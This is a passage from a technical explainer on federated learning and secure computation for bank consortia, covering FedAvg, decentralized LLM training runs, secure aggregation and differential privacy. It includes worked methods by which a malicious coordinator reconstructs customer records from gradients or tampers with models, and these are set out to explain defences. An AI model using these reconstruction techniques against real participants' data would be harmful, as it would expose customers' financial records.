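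Repeated calculations can reveal more than any single one. If the three banks' total rises from 75 to 78 on a day when only Bank C had a new case, the others know that the case cost 3 million. MPC does not prevent this, even when it carries out both additions correctly.

The protocol also cannot check whether an input is true. If Bank B entered 0 instead of 40, the banks would compute a total of 35, and only Bank B could work out the correct total by adding its 40 back. Lindell and Pinkas describe an extreme case in which one party enters an empty database and receives a tree trained entirely on the other's records. They write that no protocol can prevent this, so "a certain level of trust is anyway needed between the parties". On a joint fraud list, a wrongly entered account number could cause trouble for an innocent customer at every participating bank.

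Stronger protocols catch cheating during the computation. Lindell and Pinkas assumed honest-but-curious parties, as did Sangers and colleagues, but the Danish prototype was designed to withstand a malicious server. The bank receives a score $y$, a random number $r$ and the product $yr$, and checks that the product is correct. A server that altered the score would have to guess $r$ to change the product to match. The check does not detect false accounts in the consultancy's database.

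The secrecy also depends on who runs the servers. Roseman Labs assumes that its MPC servers do not collude, because anyone who combined their shares could reconstruct the data. In the Danish prototype, both servers ran in Amazon's cloud, so Amazon could in principle have reconstructed the data alone. The prototype's developers expected the consultancy and the Danish Bankers Association to run one server each in a commercial version.

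### The cost of training a model

Training needs far more multiplications than scoring a farm. The credit-default data that Fritsch and colleagues used has 767,431 records with up to 42 facts each. If both the records and the weights are hidden, one pass of logistic regression takes about two multiplications per fact, one for the prediction and one for the gradient, or about 64 million. At the Danish estimate of two minutes per 4,000 multiplications, preparing the random numbers for a single pass would take 22 days. With the weaker protection, which takes 20 seconds per 4,000, it would take almost four days. Training usually needs many passes.

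The Danish estimate relied on software from 2013, so these figures are an upper bound on the resources needed today. *ABY* showed that oblivious transfer offers a more efficient way to multiply, and computers have become faster. The resources needed depend on the size of the model, the number of parties, the network between them and how much cheating the protocol must withstand. The German platform is a poor guide, since matching account numbers takes much less computation than training.

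A consortium can avoid most of the overhead by doing less under encryption, as Lindell and Pinkas and the Danish developers did. The banks could each train on their own records as usual and use cryptography only to add up the results.

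## Sharing model updates instead of records, from 2016

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2016) proposed sharing model updates instead of records, so that phones could learn from what people type without uploading it. The paper named this approach federated learning and its algorithm federated averaging (FedAvg), and left the cryptography to later work. FedAvg suits banks that hold the same fields about different customers, which is called a horizontal split.

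### Federated averaging step by step

1. The coordinator sends every participant the same starting model.
2. Each participant trains that model on its own records, taking many small steps.
3. It sends back its new weights and the number of records it used.
4. The coordinator averages the weights, in proportion to those numbers.
5. The average becomes the starting model for the next round.

If participant $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ records and finishes its local training with weights $w_k$, the new shared model is

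$$w = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} \, w_k$$

Suppose three banks have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, and their local training gives some weight the values 0.40, 0.10 and −0.20. Then

$$w = 0.6 \times 0.40 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times (-0.20) = 0.25$$

The banks could send updates instead. If the weight was 0.20 at the start of the round, the updates are +0.20, −0.10 and −0.40. Their weighted average is +0.05, which again gives a new weight of 0.25. The coordinator has to trust the record counts that the banks report. If the smallest bank reported 10,000 records instead of 1,000, the new weight would be 0.04.

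If each bank takes one local step per round, using all its records, this is the exact split of the gradient described earlier. Taking more local steps reduces the number of rounds. A bank that makes $E$ passes through its $n_k$ records in batches of $B$ takes $E n_k / B$ steps, so with five passes and batches of 100, the three banks would take 300, 150 and 50 steps before averaging. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with an exchange after every step.

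Averaging the weights of two neural networks can produce a useless network even if the two behave identically, because their internal units may be in a different order. McMahan and colleagues tested averaging on pairs of networks that recognise handwritten digits, training each network on a different 600 images. The averaged network was much worse than either original when the two had started from different random weights, but better than both when they had started from the same weights. FedAvg therefore begins every round with a shared model.

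Averaging only once, after each participant has finished training, is much less reliable. In the worst case the result is no better than one participant's own model. JAM also exchanged finished models, but it avoided this problem because it combined their predictions rather than their weights.

### A few banks instead of millions of phones

Phones are often offline, and McMahan and colleagues expected them to take part only while charging and on Wi-Fi, and to upload at 1 MB per second or less. Their coordinator therefore picked a random fraction of the phones for each round. A bank consortium may instead have five participants, all known by name, each with many thousands of records and a server that is always on. All of them can take part in every round, and the coordinator can wait if one is late. A contract can also set out what each bank must do.

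FedAvg was designed mainly to reduce communication, which matters less to banks. A neural network with 42 inputs and 100 internal units, about the size that Fritsch and colleagues trained to predict defaults, has roughly 4,500 weights, or 18 kilobytes. Each bank would upload only 18 MB over 1,000 rounds. When Fritsch and colleagues used Adam, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight, taking 50 local steps per round had no major advantage over averaging after every step. Banks with small models could therefore average after every step, but each round exposes another update, so privacy may still be a reason to prefer fewer rounds.

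### What the banks have to arrange

The banks first have to agree on fields and labels. If one bank records a default after 90 days without payment and another only when it writes off the loan, the shared model will learn a mixture of the two. They also have to agree on which customers the model is for. In Fritsch and colleagues' data, the fields on past account behaviour were missing for new customers, and a single model for new and existing customers performed poorly. The researchers split the records into 415,819 with an account history and 351,612 without. A consortium would need to make the same split at every bank.

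Next, the banks need a common scale. Training goes much faster if each field has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the banks must not scale their records separately. Suppose Bank A has two customers with balances of €2,000 and €4,000, and Bank B has two with €6,000 and €12,000. On Bank A's own scale, €4,000 is above average, while across both banks it is well below the average of €6,000. To find the joint figures, each bank computes the sum $S_k$ of its values and the sum $Q_k$ of their squares. Then

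$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k S_k, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k Q_k - \mu^2}$$

The banks can add up these sums with secret sharing, as with the fraud losses earlier, without revealing their own. They can count defaults the same way. Defaults were so rare that the model largely ignored them at first, so Fritsch and colleagues used these counts to give customers who default and customers who pay equal total influence. If 2% of customers default, each customer who defaults then counts 49 times as much as each customer who pays.

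Someone also has to run the coordinator. In Fritsch and colleagues' design, even one of the banks could do this, because the coordinator has no access to the participants' records.

The rules should specify what happens when a bank drops out. If the second of the three banks above misses a round, the average rises from 0.25 to 0.31. One absence among thousands of phones would barely change the average. A bank that is often absent will end up with a model fitted to other banks' customers.

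Finally, each bank should test the shared model on its own customers. Fritsch and colleagues held back 10% of each participant's records, with the usual share of defaults, and used them to compare the shared model with one the participant trained alone. A bank can run this test without showing anyone else the records or the result.

### When the banks' customers differ

If the banks' data differ, their models move apart during local training, and the average may miss the best joint model. Suppose two banks have equally many records and a model with one weight. Bank A's loss is $2(w-1)^2$ and Bank B's is $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$. The joint loss is lowest at $w = 0.8$, closer to Bank A's minimum because its loss rises more steeply. If each bank takes one small step per round, the average moves towards 0.8. But if each bank trains until its own loss stops falling, Bank A reaches 1 and Bank B reaches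 0, so the average is 0.5. More rounds do not help, because the banks return to 1 and 0 each time.

FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues introduced in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, discourages each participant from straying too far from the shared model. In a round that starts from the weights $w_t$, participant $k$ minimises

$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

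where $F_k$ is its own loss and $\mu$ (no longer a mean) sets the strength of the pull. With $\mu = 4$ and a start at 0, Bank A now stops at 0.5 and Bank B stays at 0, so the first average is 0.25. Over further rounds it settles at about 0.71, much closer to 0.8. A larger $\mu$ brings it closer still but takes more rounds.

Server-side optimisers change the coordinator's step instead. The coordinator treats the average update as a direction and decides how far to move. With momentum, for example, it carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so changes that persist build up and changes that keep reversing cancel out. This can make training faster and steadier, but in the two-bank example the model would still end at 0.5, where the banks' updates of +0.5 and −0.5 average to zero. Another method, SCAFFOLD, removes the error in this example by correcting every local step for the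 difference between the participant's gradient and the average gradient. Each participant has to store its correction between rounds, which is easier for a bank than for a phone that may never take part again.

Even the best joint model may suit a particular bank poorly. Fritsch and colleagues treated the 14 countries in their data as separate participants. They point out that business customers in Germany, which exports cars and machinery, are hardly comparable with those in an oil economy such as Saudi Arabia. The shared model did better than the local ones when each participant had few training records, but worse when they had many, especially with logistic regression, which needs less data than a neural network. When the researchers redistributed all the records at random, so that the participants no longer differed, the shared model did better in every case.

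A large bank with unusual customers may therefore gain nothing from a simple shared model. It could train the shared model further on its own records. *Federated Learning Architecture* (Karatas, Ertug and colleagues, 2026) recommends personalised models of this sort. In its tests on two medical datasets and one from a bank's marketing, differences between participants' data significantly affected the results.

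### WeBank and the first credit models

WeBank, a Chinese online bank, did much to bring federated learning into finance. In 2019 it released FATE (Federated AI Technology Enabler), free software that lets organisations run the rounds and encrypt what they exchange. That year some of its researchers also co-wrote the paper that set out the distinction between horizontal and vertical splits. The vertical kind is useful to a lender whose partner, such as a retailer, holds different data about the same customers.

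Published credit results can look better than they are. Kennedy and colleagues describe a simulation in which 14 lenders used FedAvg to predict defaults in records from the US mortgage company Freddie Mac. The shared model had an F1 score of 0.982, against 0.927 for models that the lenders trained alone, and it stayed ahead when the researchers left out the lenders with the most data. Kennedy and colleagues call this an optimistic upper bound, because the loans date from the 2006–2009 mortgage crisis and real participants would have more uneven data and might drop out. The shared model also beat one trained on all the records in one place, which is another reason for caution. Central training can use everything that FedAvg uses, so the researchers may not have tuned the central model well, and perhaps not the local ones either.

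### Training on distant processors

The same method can divide one large training job among processors in different places. Participants usually do this because the model is too big for any one of them to train in reasonable time, but the size of the updates makes it difficult. In an ordinary data centre, the processors exchange gradients after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one such exchange would take eight days for a language model with 671 billion weights, and the whole training would take about 5,000 years.

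Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted FedAvg to this problem at Google DeepMind. Each of $k$ groups of processors, called workers, has a copy of the model and its own share of the training text:

1. Every worker starts from the shared weights $\theta^{(t-1)}$.
2. It takes $H$ steps alone, typically 500, with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and arrives at weights $\theta_i^{(t)}$.
3. The workers average how far they have moved:

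$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right)$$

4. A second optimiser uses $\Delta^{(t)}$ as if it were a gradient and produces the next shared weights, $\theta^{(t)}$.

If the second optimiser simply subtracts $\Delta^{(t)}$, the method is FedAvg with equal shares. Douillard and colleagues found that this performed poorly and that Nesterov momentum worked best.

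Perplexity, the measure used to compare the methods, is roughly the number of equally likely next words among which a model is choosing, so lower is better. Eight workers that exchanged weights every 500 steps reached a perplexity of 15.02. Eight that exchanged gradients at every step, with the same data and computation, reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as much. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher when workers exchanged weights every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50. Results were about as good when the workers had text on different subjects, so the drift between banks may be less of a problem for large language models.

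These models had at most 400 million weights. Epoch AI estimates from later, larger experiments that using eight workers instead of one reduces the effective computation by a factor of 1.5. If this trend held up to 10,000 workers, the method would need about six times as much computation as training in a single data centre.

### The largest runs with separate owners

The largest completed training run on machines with separate owners appears to be that of Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training it on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). According to *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026), anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 processors could join, and about 20 participants did. The organisers scored the participants' updates and paid for useful ones through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network.

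The participants exchanged parts of their updates every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 numbers, each participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction that cut an upload for the whole model from 288 GB to about 2 GB. Each participant kept most of what it had not sent and added it to its next update, so small changes that persisted were eventually sent.

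The table compares it with two earlier runs that admitted only approved participants. The last column gives results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score about 25%.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Who could join | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 24.2% |
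| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with the hardware | 67.1% |

Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model of about the same size trained in an ordinary data centre, scored 65.6% on the same test but did better than Covenant-72B on several others. Clark writes that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a little dated for 2026. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the biggest models.

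Later reports describe larger models, but only in demonstrations. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a model with 100 billion weights that the company Macrocosmos split among processors in five US data centres, each holding part of it. The company rented all 48 processors itself and stopped training after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant's total. Victor's *Bittensor This Week* reports a demonstration of a model with 176 billion weights on four machines linked over the internet.

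*Teutonic-I*, by dendriteholdings, describes an open contest in the summer of 2026 that trained a model without averaging. Participants took the best model so far, trained it further on their own and submitted the result, which replaced the previous best only if it predicted text measurably better. After 70 days and 203 replacements, the contest had produced a model with 10 billion weights.

Open participation did not prevent a dispute over who was in charge. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, later left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant's founder accused a Bittensor co-founder of asserting authority over Covenant's part of the network.

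### Shared computing for banks

AI companies organised all these runs, several of them around cryptocurrencies, and none involved banks pooling their processors. Banks have less reason to do so, because fraud and credit models like those above fit on one machine. Language models can also be trained on public web text, which anyone may see, but a bank that borrowed a competitor's processors to train on customer records would have to send the records there, which is what federated learning is meant to avoid. Pooled processors would make more sense for a general model that the banks first train together on public text and then each adapt on their own premises.

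Some banks can instead use computing that a regulator arranges. In 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the technology park Cyberport opened a test environment where banks can try generative AI on Cyberport's supercomputer. In 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Nvidia announced a similar facility for financial firms. Firms use both facilities for their own experiments, so they have to trust the operator of the machines but do not depend on a competitor's work.

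## What model updates reveal, and how to hide them, from 2017

A bank acting as coordinator would receive the other banks' updates, and in the simplest case it could recover a record from an update by division. Fritsch and colleagues, however, thought one of the banks could take this role, since it would have no access to the others' records.

### Recovering a record by division

Logistic regression multiplies the facts about a customer, $x$, by weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$, called the bias. The first layer of many neural networks does the same:

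$$z = Wx + b$$

To train on one record, the program calculates how fast the loss $L$ rises as $z$ rises. This error signal, $s = \partial L / \partial z$, determines both gradients. The gradient for each weight is the signal times the fact which that weight multiplies, and the gradient for the bias is the signal alone. Dividing the first by the second leaves the record:

$$\nabla_W L = s\,x, \qquad \nabla_b L = s, \qquad \frac{\nabla_W L}{\nabla_b L} = x$$

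Suppose a bank trains on a single payment with the facts $x = (2, 5)$ and gets an error signal of 0.3. It sends gradients of (0.6, 1.5) for the weights and 0.3 for the bias. The coordinator divides 0.6 and 1.5 by 0.3 and recovers the payment's facts, (2, 5). Sending new weights instead of gradients would not hide the payment, because the coordinator knows the old weights and can subtract them, and the learning rate cancels in the division.

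The label leaks as well. In logistic regression, the error signal is the predicted probability of fraud minus the label, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment. If the model predicts a 30% chance of fraud, the signal is 0.3 for a legitimate payment and −0.7 for a fraudulent one, so the sign reveals the label. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that gradients also reveal the true label in neural networks trained with the usual loss function for classification.

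### What larger batches change

Banks normally average the gradients of many records. Suppose the batch also contains a payment of (4, 1) with an error signal of −0.1. The gradients now add up to (0.2, 1.4) and 0.2, and dividing the first by the second gives (1, 7), a mixture of the two payments with weights of 1.5 and −0.5. Such weights always add up to 1, and Bouros and Liavas (2026) use this fact to improve their reconstructions in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*.

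Logistic regression produces only one mixture per update, but a neural network may have 1,000 units in its first layer, each with its own weights. In a common design (ReLU), a unit passes on a signal only if its $z$ is positive, so each unit responds to only some of the payments. If only one payment in the batch activates a unit, dividing that unit's weight gradients by its bias gradient recovers the payment exactly.

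Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, extended this by using each recovered record to try to isolate others. Suppose one unit responds only to the first payment and another to both. The coordinator recovers the first payment, runs it through its own copy of the model and calculates what it contributed to the second unit's totals. If that was (0.6, 1.5) and 0.3, subtracting it leaves (−0.4, −0.1) and −0.1. Dividing (−0.4, −0.1) by −0.1 gives the second payment, (4, 1).

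The test used an untrained network with 1,000 first-layer units and a table of readings from smartphone motion sensors. A coordinator that only read the gradients recovered every record in batches of 64, 47.5% of records in batches of 128 and 11.5% in batches of 256. A coordinator that could also alter the model's biases, and had a sample of similar data, recovered whole batches of up to 512 records.

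Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi observed that unusual images were recovered from model updates first, because they activate units that few others do. If the same holds for payments, a bank's most exposed customers would be its largest and those with the strangest transactions, which include many of the frauds.

### Searching for data that fit the update

These divisions need the exact gradient from a single step. When a bank takes several local steps, its update combines gradients computed with slightly different weights, so the divisions no longer give exact results. An attacker can instead search for records that would have produced a similar update.

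Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced this kind of search for single-step gradients. The attacker starts with a random record $x'$ and label $y'$, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them to bring it closer to the gradient $g$ that the participant sent:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \; \lVert \nabla_w L(x', y') - g \rVert^2$$

The method reproduced photographs almost perfectly. It also recovered a sentence from a conference website, starting from random words. Larger batches took longer. Zhu and colleagues attacked untrained networks that they had modified so that the search would work.

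Bank data are harder to attack than photographs in one respect, because errors in the reconstruction are harder to spot. A made-up customer aged 43 with a balance of €2,100 looks as plausible as a real one. Vero, Balunović and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *TabLeak* by running the search many times from different starting points, taking the median of the results and trusting the fields on which the runs agreed. In their main tests, they used a US census dataset and assumed that the attacker knew the labels. The last column of the table shows how many fields an attacker would get right by drawing random values with realistic frequencies.

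| Records | Local training | Fields recovered | Fields guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | One step | 95.2% | 53.9% |
| 32 | One step | 79.3% | 58.0% |
| 128 | One step | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| 32 | 40 steps (10 passes) | 73.7% | 57.7% |

With 128 records, the attack was only ten percentage points more accurate than guessing. But in the quarter of fields on which the runs agreed most, about 94% of the values were correct, and an attacker can identify that quarter without knowing the true values. Some of these fields may have been easy to guess, for example because almost everyone had the same value.

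The attack worked much better on larger models. With batches of 32, it recovered 89.6% of fields from a network with three layers of 400 units. Against logistic regression it did worse than guessing, while the best rival method scored 61.3%. A bank that can use a smaller model therefore gets some protection without adding a separate defence.

### How serious the threat is

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, call reconstruction attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They proved that reconstruction becomes harder as participants take more local steps. In their tests, attacks succeeded only early in training, and simple processing such as rounding the updates was an effective defence.

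Part of this assessment is out of date. Du and colleagues wrote that a coordinator that follows the protocol could recover only a single image by algebra, but Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered about 95% of the images in batches of 128. The weakening of attacks as training proceeds also gives limited protection, because a coordinator can attack in the first round. Vero and colleagues' attack recovered 79.1% of fields at first and 64.5% after 15 passes through the data. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) also lists attacks that accumulate information over several rounds.

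An update still reveals the most when banks average after every local step, so banks that do this should use very large batches.

### A coordinator that tampers with the model

A malicious coordinator can choose weights that make the participants' records easy to separate. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, did this as follows:

1. The coordinator gives all 1,000 first-layer units the same weights but different biases. Each unit then computes the same score for a record, but responds only if the score is above its own threshold.
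2. The participant trains on this model and returns its gradients.
3. The coordinator subtracts each unit's gradient from that of the unit with the next lower threshold, after correcting for the later layers. This leaves the contribution of the records whose scores lie between the two thresholds.
4. If there is only one such record, division recovers it. If there are more, the coordinator places new thresholds between them in the next round.

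The coordinator can use an algebraic test to check whether it has isolated a single record, so it knows which reconstructions are right. On census data about income, the attack recovered all 2,048 of a participant's records exactly in 11 rounds. The attacker needed only the possible range of each field, not a sample of similar data.

Local training steps reduced the number of records the attack recovered but did not prevent recovery. With 1,024 records in batches of 128, the attack recovered about 560 after 30 rounds when the participant made one pass through its data per round, and about 260 when it made five. The learning rate in this test was very small, which probably helped the attacker because the weights hardly changed during local training.

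Du and colleagues consider such tampering unrealistic because participants could easily detect it. A thousand units with identical weights would look odd to anyone who checked, but Diana and colleagues assume that participants train on whatever they receive. Some other attacks require the coordinator to add a conspicuous layer to the model, but *ARES* (2026) describes one that works on large batches without such a layer. Banks should therefore check the model's weights as well as its structure.

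### Membership and business secrets

In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data, without needing to reconstruct any records. For a bank's model, a match would reveal that the person is a customer or, if the model was trained only on confirmed money mules, that the person is one of them.

*DeSIA* (2025) describes the attack as a game. A defender tosses a coin to decide whether to remove the target person or someone else from the data. The attacker sees the results computed from the remaining data and guesses which of the two was removed. Random guessing wins half the time, so the leak is measured by how far the attacker's success rate exceeds 50%.

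*Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) reports a test on models that classify photographs. An attacker who saw a participant's unprotected update tried to identify records used in training, and between 61% and 70% of the records the attacker picked had been used.

Updates can also reveal facts about the bank itself. Suppose a consortium starts logistic regression with all weights at zero, so the model gives every payment a 50% chance of being fraud. The error signal is then 0.5 for each legitimate payment and −0.5 for each fraud. If a bank takes one step on all its records and 2% of its payments are fraudulent, its average gradient for the bias is

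$$0.98 \times 0.5 + 0.02 \times (-0.5) = 0.48$$

The coordinator subtracts this from 0.5 to get the bank's fraud rate. No customer's record has leaked, but a competitor might value the fraud rate more than any single record.

### Secure aggregation

The coordinator needs only the total of the updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol, designed at Google, that hides everything else. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so all the masks cancel in the total.

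Suppose Banks A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1 for some weight. A and B agree on a mask of 10, A and C on 3, and B and C on 6.

| Bank | Update | Mask of A and B | Mask of A and C | Mask of B and C | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +10 | +3 | | 17 |
| B | 7 | −10 | | +6 | 3 |
| C | 1 | | −3 | −6 | −8 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The coordinator sees 17, 3 and −8, which add up to 12. The real protocol works modulo a large number, as in the secret sharing described earlier, so that a masked value on its own could stand for any update. For a weighted average, each bank multiplies its update by its record count, then masks both the result and the count.

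A model with a million weights needs a million masks per pair of banks, but the banks do not have to send each other that many numbers. Each bank raises a public number to a secret power and publishes the result. It then raises every other bank's result to its own secret power, which gives each pair the same secret number, as in private set intersection. Both banks in a pair use a generator to expand this number into as many masks as they need. The coordinator can relay all the messages without learning the masks.

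Dropouts are the difficult part. If C agrees on masks but never sends its update, the coordinator gets 17 + 3 = 20 instead of 11, the correct total for A and B. The extra 9 is left over from their masks with C. Each participant therefore splits its secret key into shares at the start and gives one to each of the others. If enough of them send in their shares of C's key, the coordinator can reconstruct C's masks and subtract them.

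But if C was only slow and its −8 arrives later, the coordinator could add back the 9 and read C's update, 1. So each participant also adds a private mask, which it splits into shares as well. If a participant drops out, the others reveal their shares of its key. Otherwise, they reveal their shares of its private mask. They never reveal both for the same participant.

With 1,024 phones and updates of about a million numbers each, a participant had to send and receive 1.73 times as much data as without protection. A few banks with reliable servers would easily handle this extra traffic. If a bank dropped out during a round, the others could also restart the round with new masks.

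### When there are only a few banks

Bonawitz and colleagues designed their method for large groups of phone users, and its protection is much weaker in a small group. If only A and B take part, A can subtract its own 4 from the total of 11 and learn that B sent 7. With three banks, two can pool their values to work out the third's. A consortium should therefore decide how many colluding members it wants to withstand, and admit at least two more banks than that.

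The total is itself an update. If three banks each take one step on 20 records, the total equals the gradient of a single batch of 60. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered every sensor record from batches of 64, so the coordinator might recover all 60 bank records. It would not know which bank each record came from, although an account number or branch code could reveal this.

Comparing the totals of successive rounds can also expose one bank's update, as it exposed Bank C's new fraud loss in the earlier example. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a more systematic method that combines the totals of many rounds to infer whether a particular participant's data include a given record.

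*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a malicious coordinator can defeat the protocol by sending different models to different participants. For example, it could send A and B a model in which every unit in one layer always outputs zero. Their gradients for that layer would be zero, so its total would be C's gradient alone. The attack works with any number of participants, even if the cryptography is perfect.

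Banks can defend against this more easily than phone users can. They know one another, so before training they can compare hashes of the models they received. If the coordinator publishes every total, each bank can also compute the next model itself and check it against the coordinator's version. This would expose planted weights like those of Diana and colleagues, as long as the banks agreed on the starting model. The banks also need to register their signing keys with one another. Otherwise, a coordinator could invent two of the three participants and, knowing their updates, work out the third participant's update.

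### Differential privacy

Usynin, Ziller and colleagues, in *Distributed Machine Learning and the Semblance of Trust*, distinguish input privacy, which means that nobody else sees the data during the computation, from output privacy, which limits what people can learn from the result. Secure aggregation, like other forms of MPC, provides only input privacy. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) makes this point about a medical example.

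Differential privacy provides the second by adding random noise. Let $M$ be a training procedure that includes noise, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Any model that training produces would have been almost as likely without any one person's record. The small number $\delta$ allows for rare failures of this guarantee, and should be far below one divided by the number of records.

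In the membership game, if $\delta$ is zero, no attacker can guess right more often than $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. This limit is 52.5% for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, 73% for 1 and 99.97% for 8. At 8 the guarantee offers almost no protection, although real attacks may succeed much less often than the limit allows.

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the result. For a single release with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, normally distributed noise needs a standard deviation of about 3.7 times the sensitivity. *DPFedBank* (He, Lin and Montoya, 2024), a proposal for financial institutions, requires a standard deviation of only the sensitivity divided by $\varepsilon$, which is too little. With $\varepsilon = 1$, this satisfies the definition only if $\delta$ is about 0.13 or more, which is far too high.

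### Training with noise

The standard way to train with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which researchers at Google published in 2016:

1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each record in the batch separately.
2. Clip it. If its length exceeds a limit $C$, shrink it to that length.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ to each weight's total.
4. Divide by the number of records in the batch, $B$, and take a training step as usual.

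$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

The gradient for the payment (2, 5), with the bias included, is (0.6, 1.5, 0.3), which has a length of 1.64. Clipping with $C = 1$ limits the payment's influence by shrinking the gradient to (0.365, 0.913, 0.183), but it doesn't hide the payment, because dividing the first two numbers by the third still gives (2, 5). If the random noise is (−0.7, 0.4, 0.9), the bank sends (−0.335, 1.313, 1.083), and the same division gives (−0.31, 1.21), which has little to do with the payment.

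The noise also ruins the update in a batch of one, but in a batch of 1,000 the same amount of noise is added to a much larger sum of gradients, so the model can still learn. Every step uses up some privacy, so the training program keeps a running total of $\varepsilon$ and stops when the total reaches the agreed budget. The total grows more slowly if each step uses a small random sample of the records.

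The loss of accuracy from added noise varied between experiments, partly because the tasks differed. Zhu and colleagues found that noise with a variance of 0.01 stopped their attack but reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 76.3% to 45.3%. Vero and colleagues found that, on census data, noise with a scale of 0.01 made the attack no better than guessing, while the model's accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 84.4%. Neither group clipped the gradients, so the noise provided no formal privacy guarantee.

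Clipping and noise are likely to harm fraud models more than the census result suggests. A model that predicts most payments are legitimate makes its largest errors on frauds, so frauds produce the largest gradients, and clipping shrinks those most. There are also few fraud gradients to outweigh the noise. The resulting loss in fraud detection would barely change accuracy but would lower F1. A study by NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, BNY and RBC, described later, measured this loss.

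The banks also have to decide who adds the noise. If the coordinator does it, they must trust it with the exact total. If each bank adds enough noise to protect its own update, the total contains more noise than necessary. With secure aggregation, each bank can add only part of the noise. If three banks each add noise with a standard deviation of 0.58, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 1, because the variances add. But two colluding banks can subtract their own noise, leaving only the third bank's 0.58. To withstand this, each bank would have to add the full amount, which would make the noise in the total 1.7 times as large.

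### Protecting a customer and protecting a bank

The guarantee covers whatever the banks count as one record. If each payment is a record, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 per payment becomes 10 for a customer with 20 payments, which is hardly any protection. To protect customers, a bank has to clip each customer's total contribution instead. Someone with accounts at two banks still counts twice unless the banks compare their customer lists.

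Differential privacy barely protects a bank's own statistics. Suppose a bank has 100,000 payments, and a competitor wants to know whether its fraud rate is 1% or 2%. The two cases differ in 1,000 records, so the limit on what the competitor can learn is 1,000 times $\varepsilon$. Differential privacy is designed to hide individuals while letting general patterns through, and a bank's fraud rate is a general pattern.

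The banks could hide whether any one of them took part by treating each bank as one record, clipping its update to a length of 1 and adding noise, but with only three banks the model would learn nothing. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 per weight in a single round, while the entire average update has a length of at most 1. The method works well with 10,000 phones because the standard deviation would then be only about 0.0004 per weight.

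A small consortium therefore cannot rely on noise to protect its members' business secrets. It can hide individual updates with secure aggregation, but each bank still learns their total and can tell from the finished model roughly what fraud looks like across the group, so contracts have to protect that information.

*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a joint project in which competing drug companies used secure aggregation without adding noise, which would have made the model worse. A company could still find out that someone in the group had used a particular training record, but not who, as long as everyone took part in every round. The partners used legal controls to address this and considered the remaining risk acceptable. Secure aggregation also made it harder to measure each company's contribution, and it hides false updates as well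 as honest ones.

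## False and harmful contributions, from 2017

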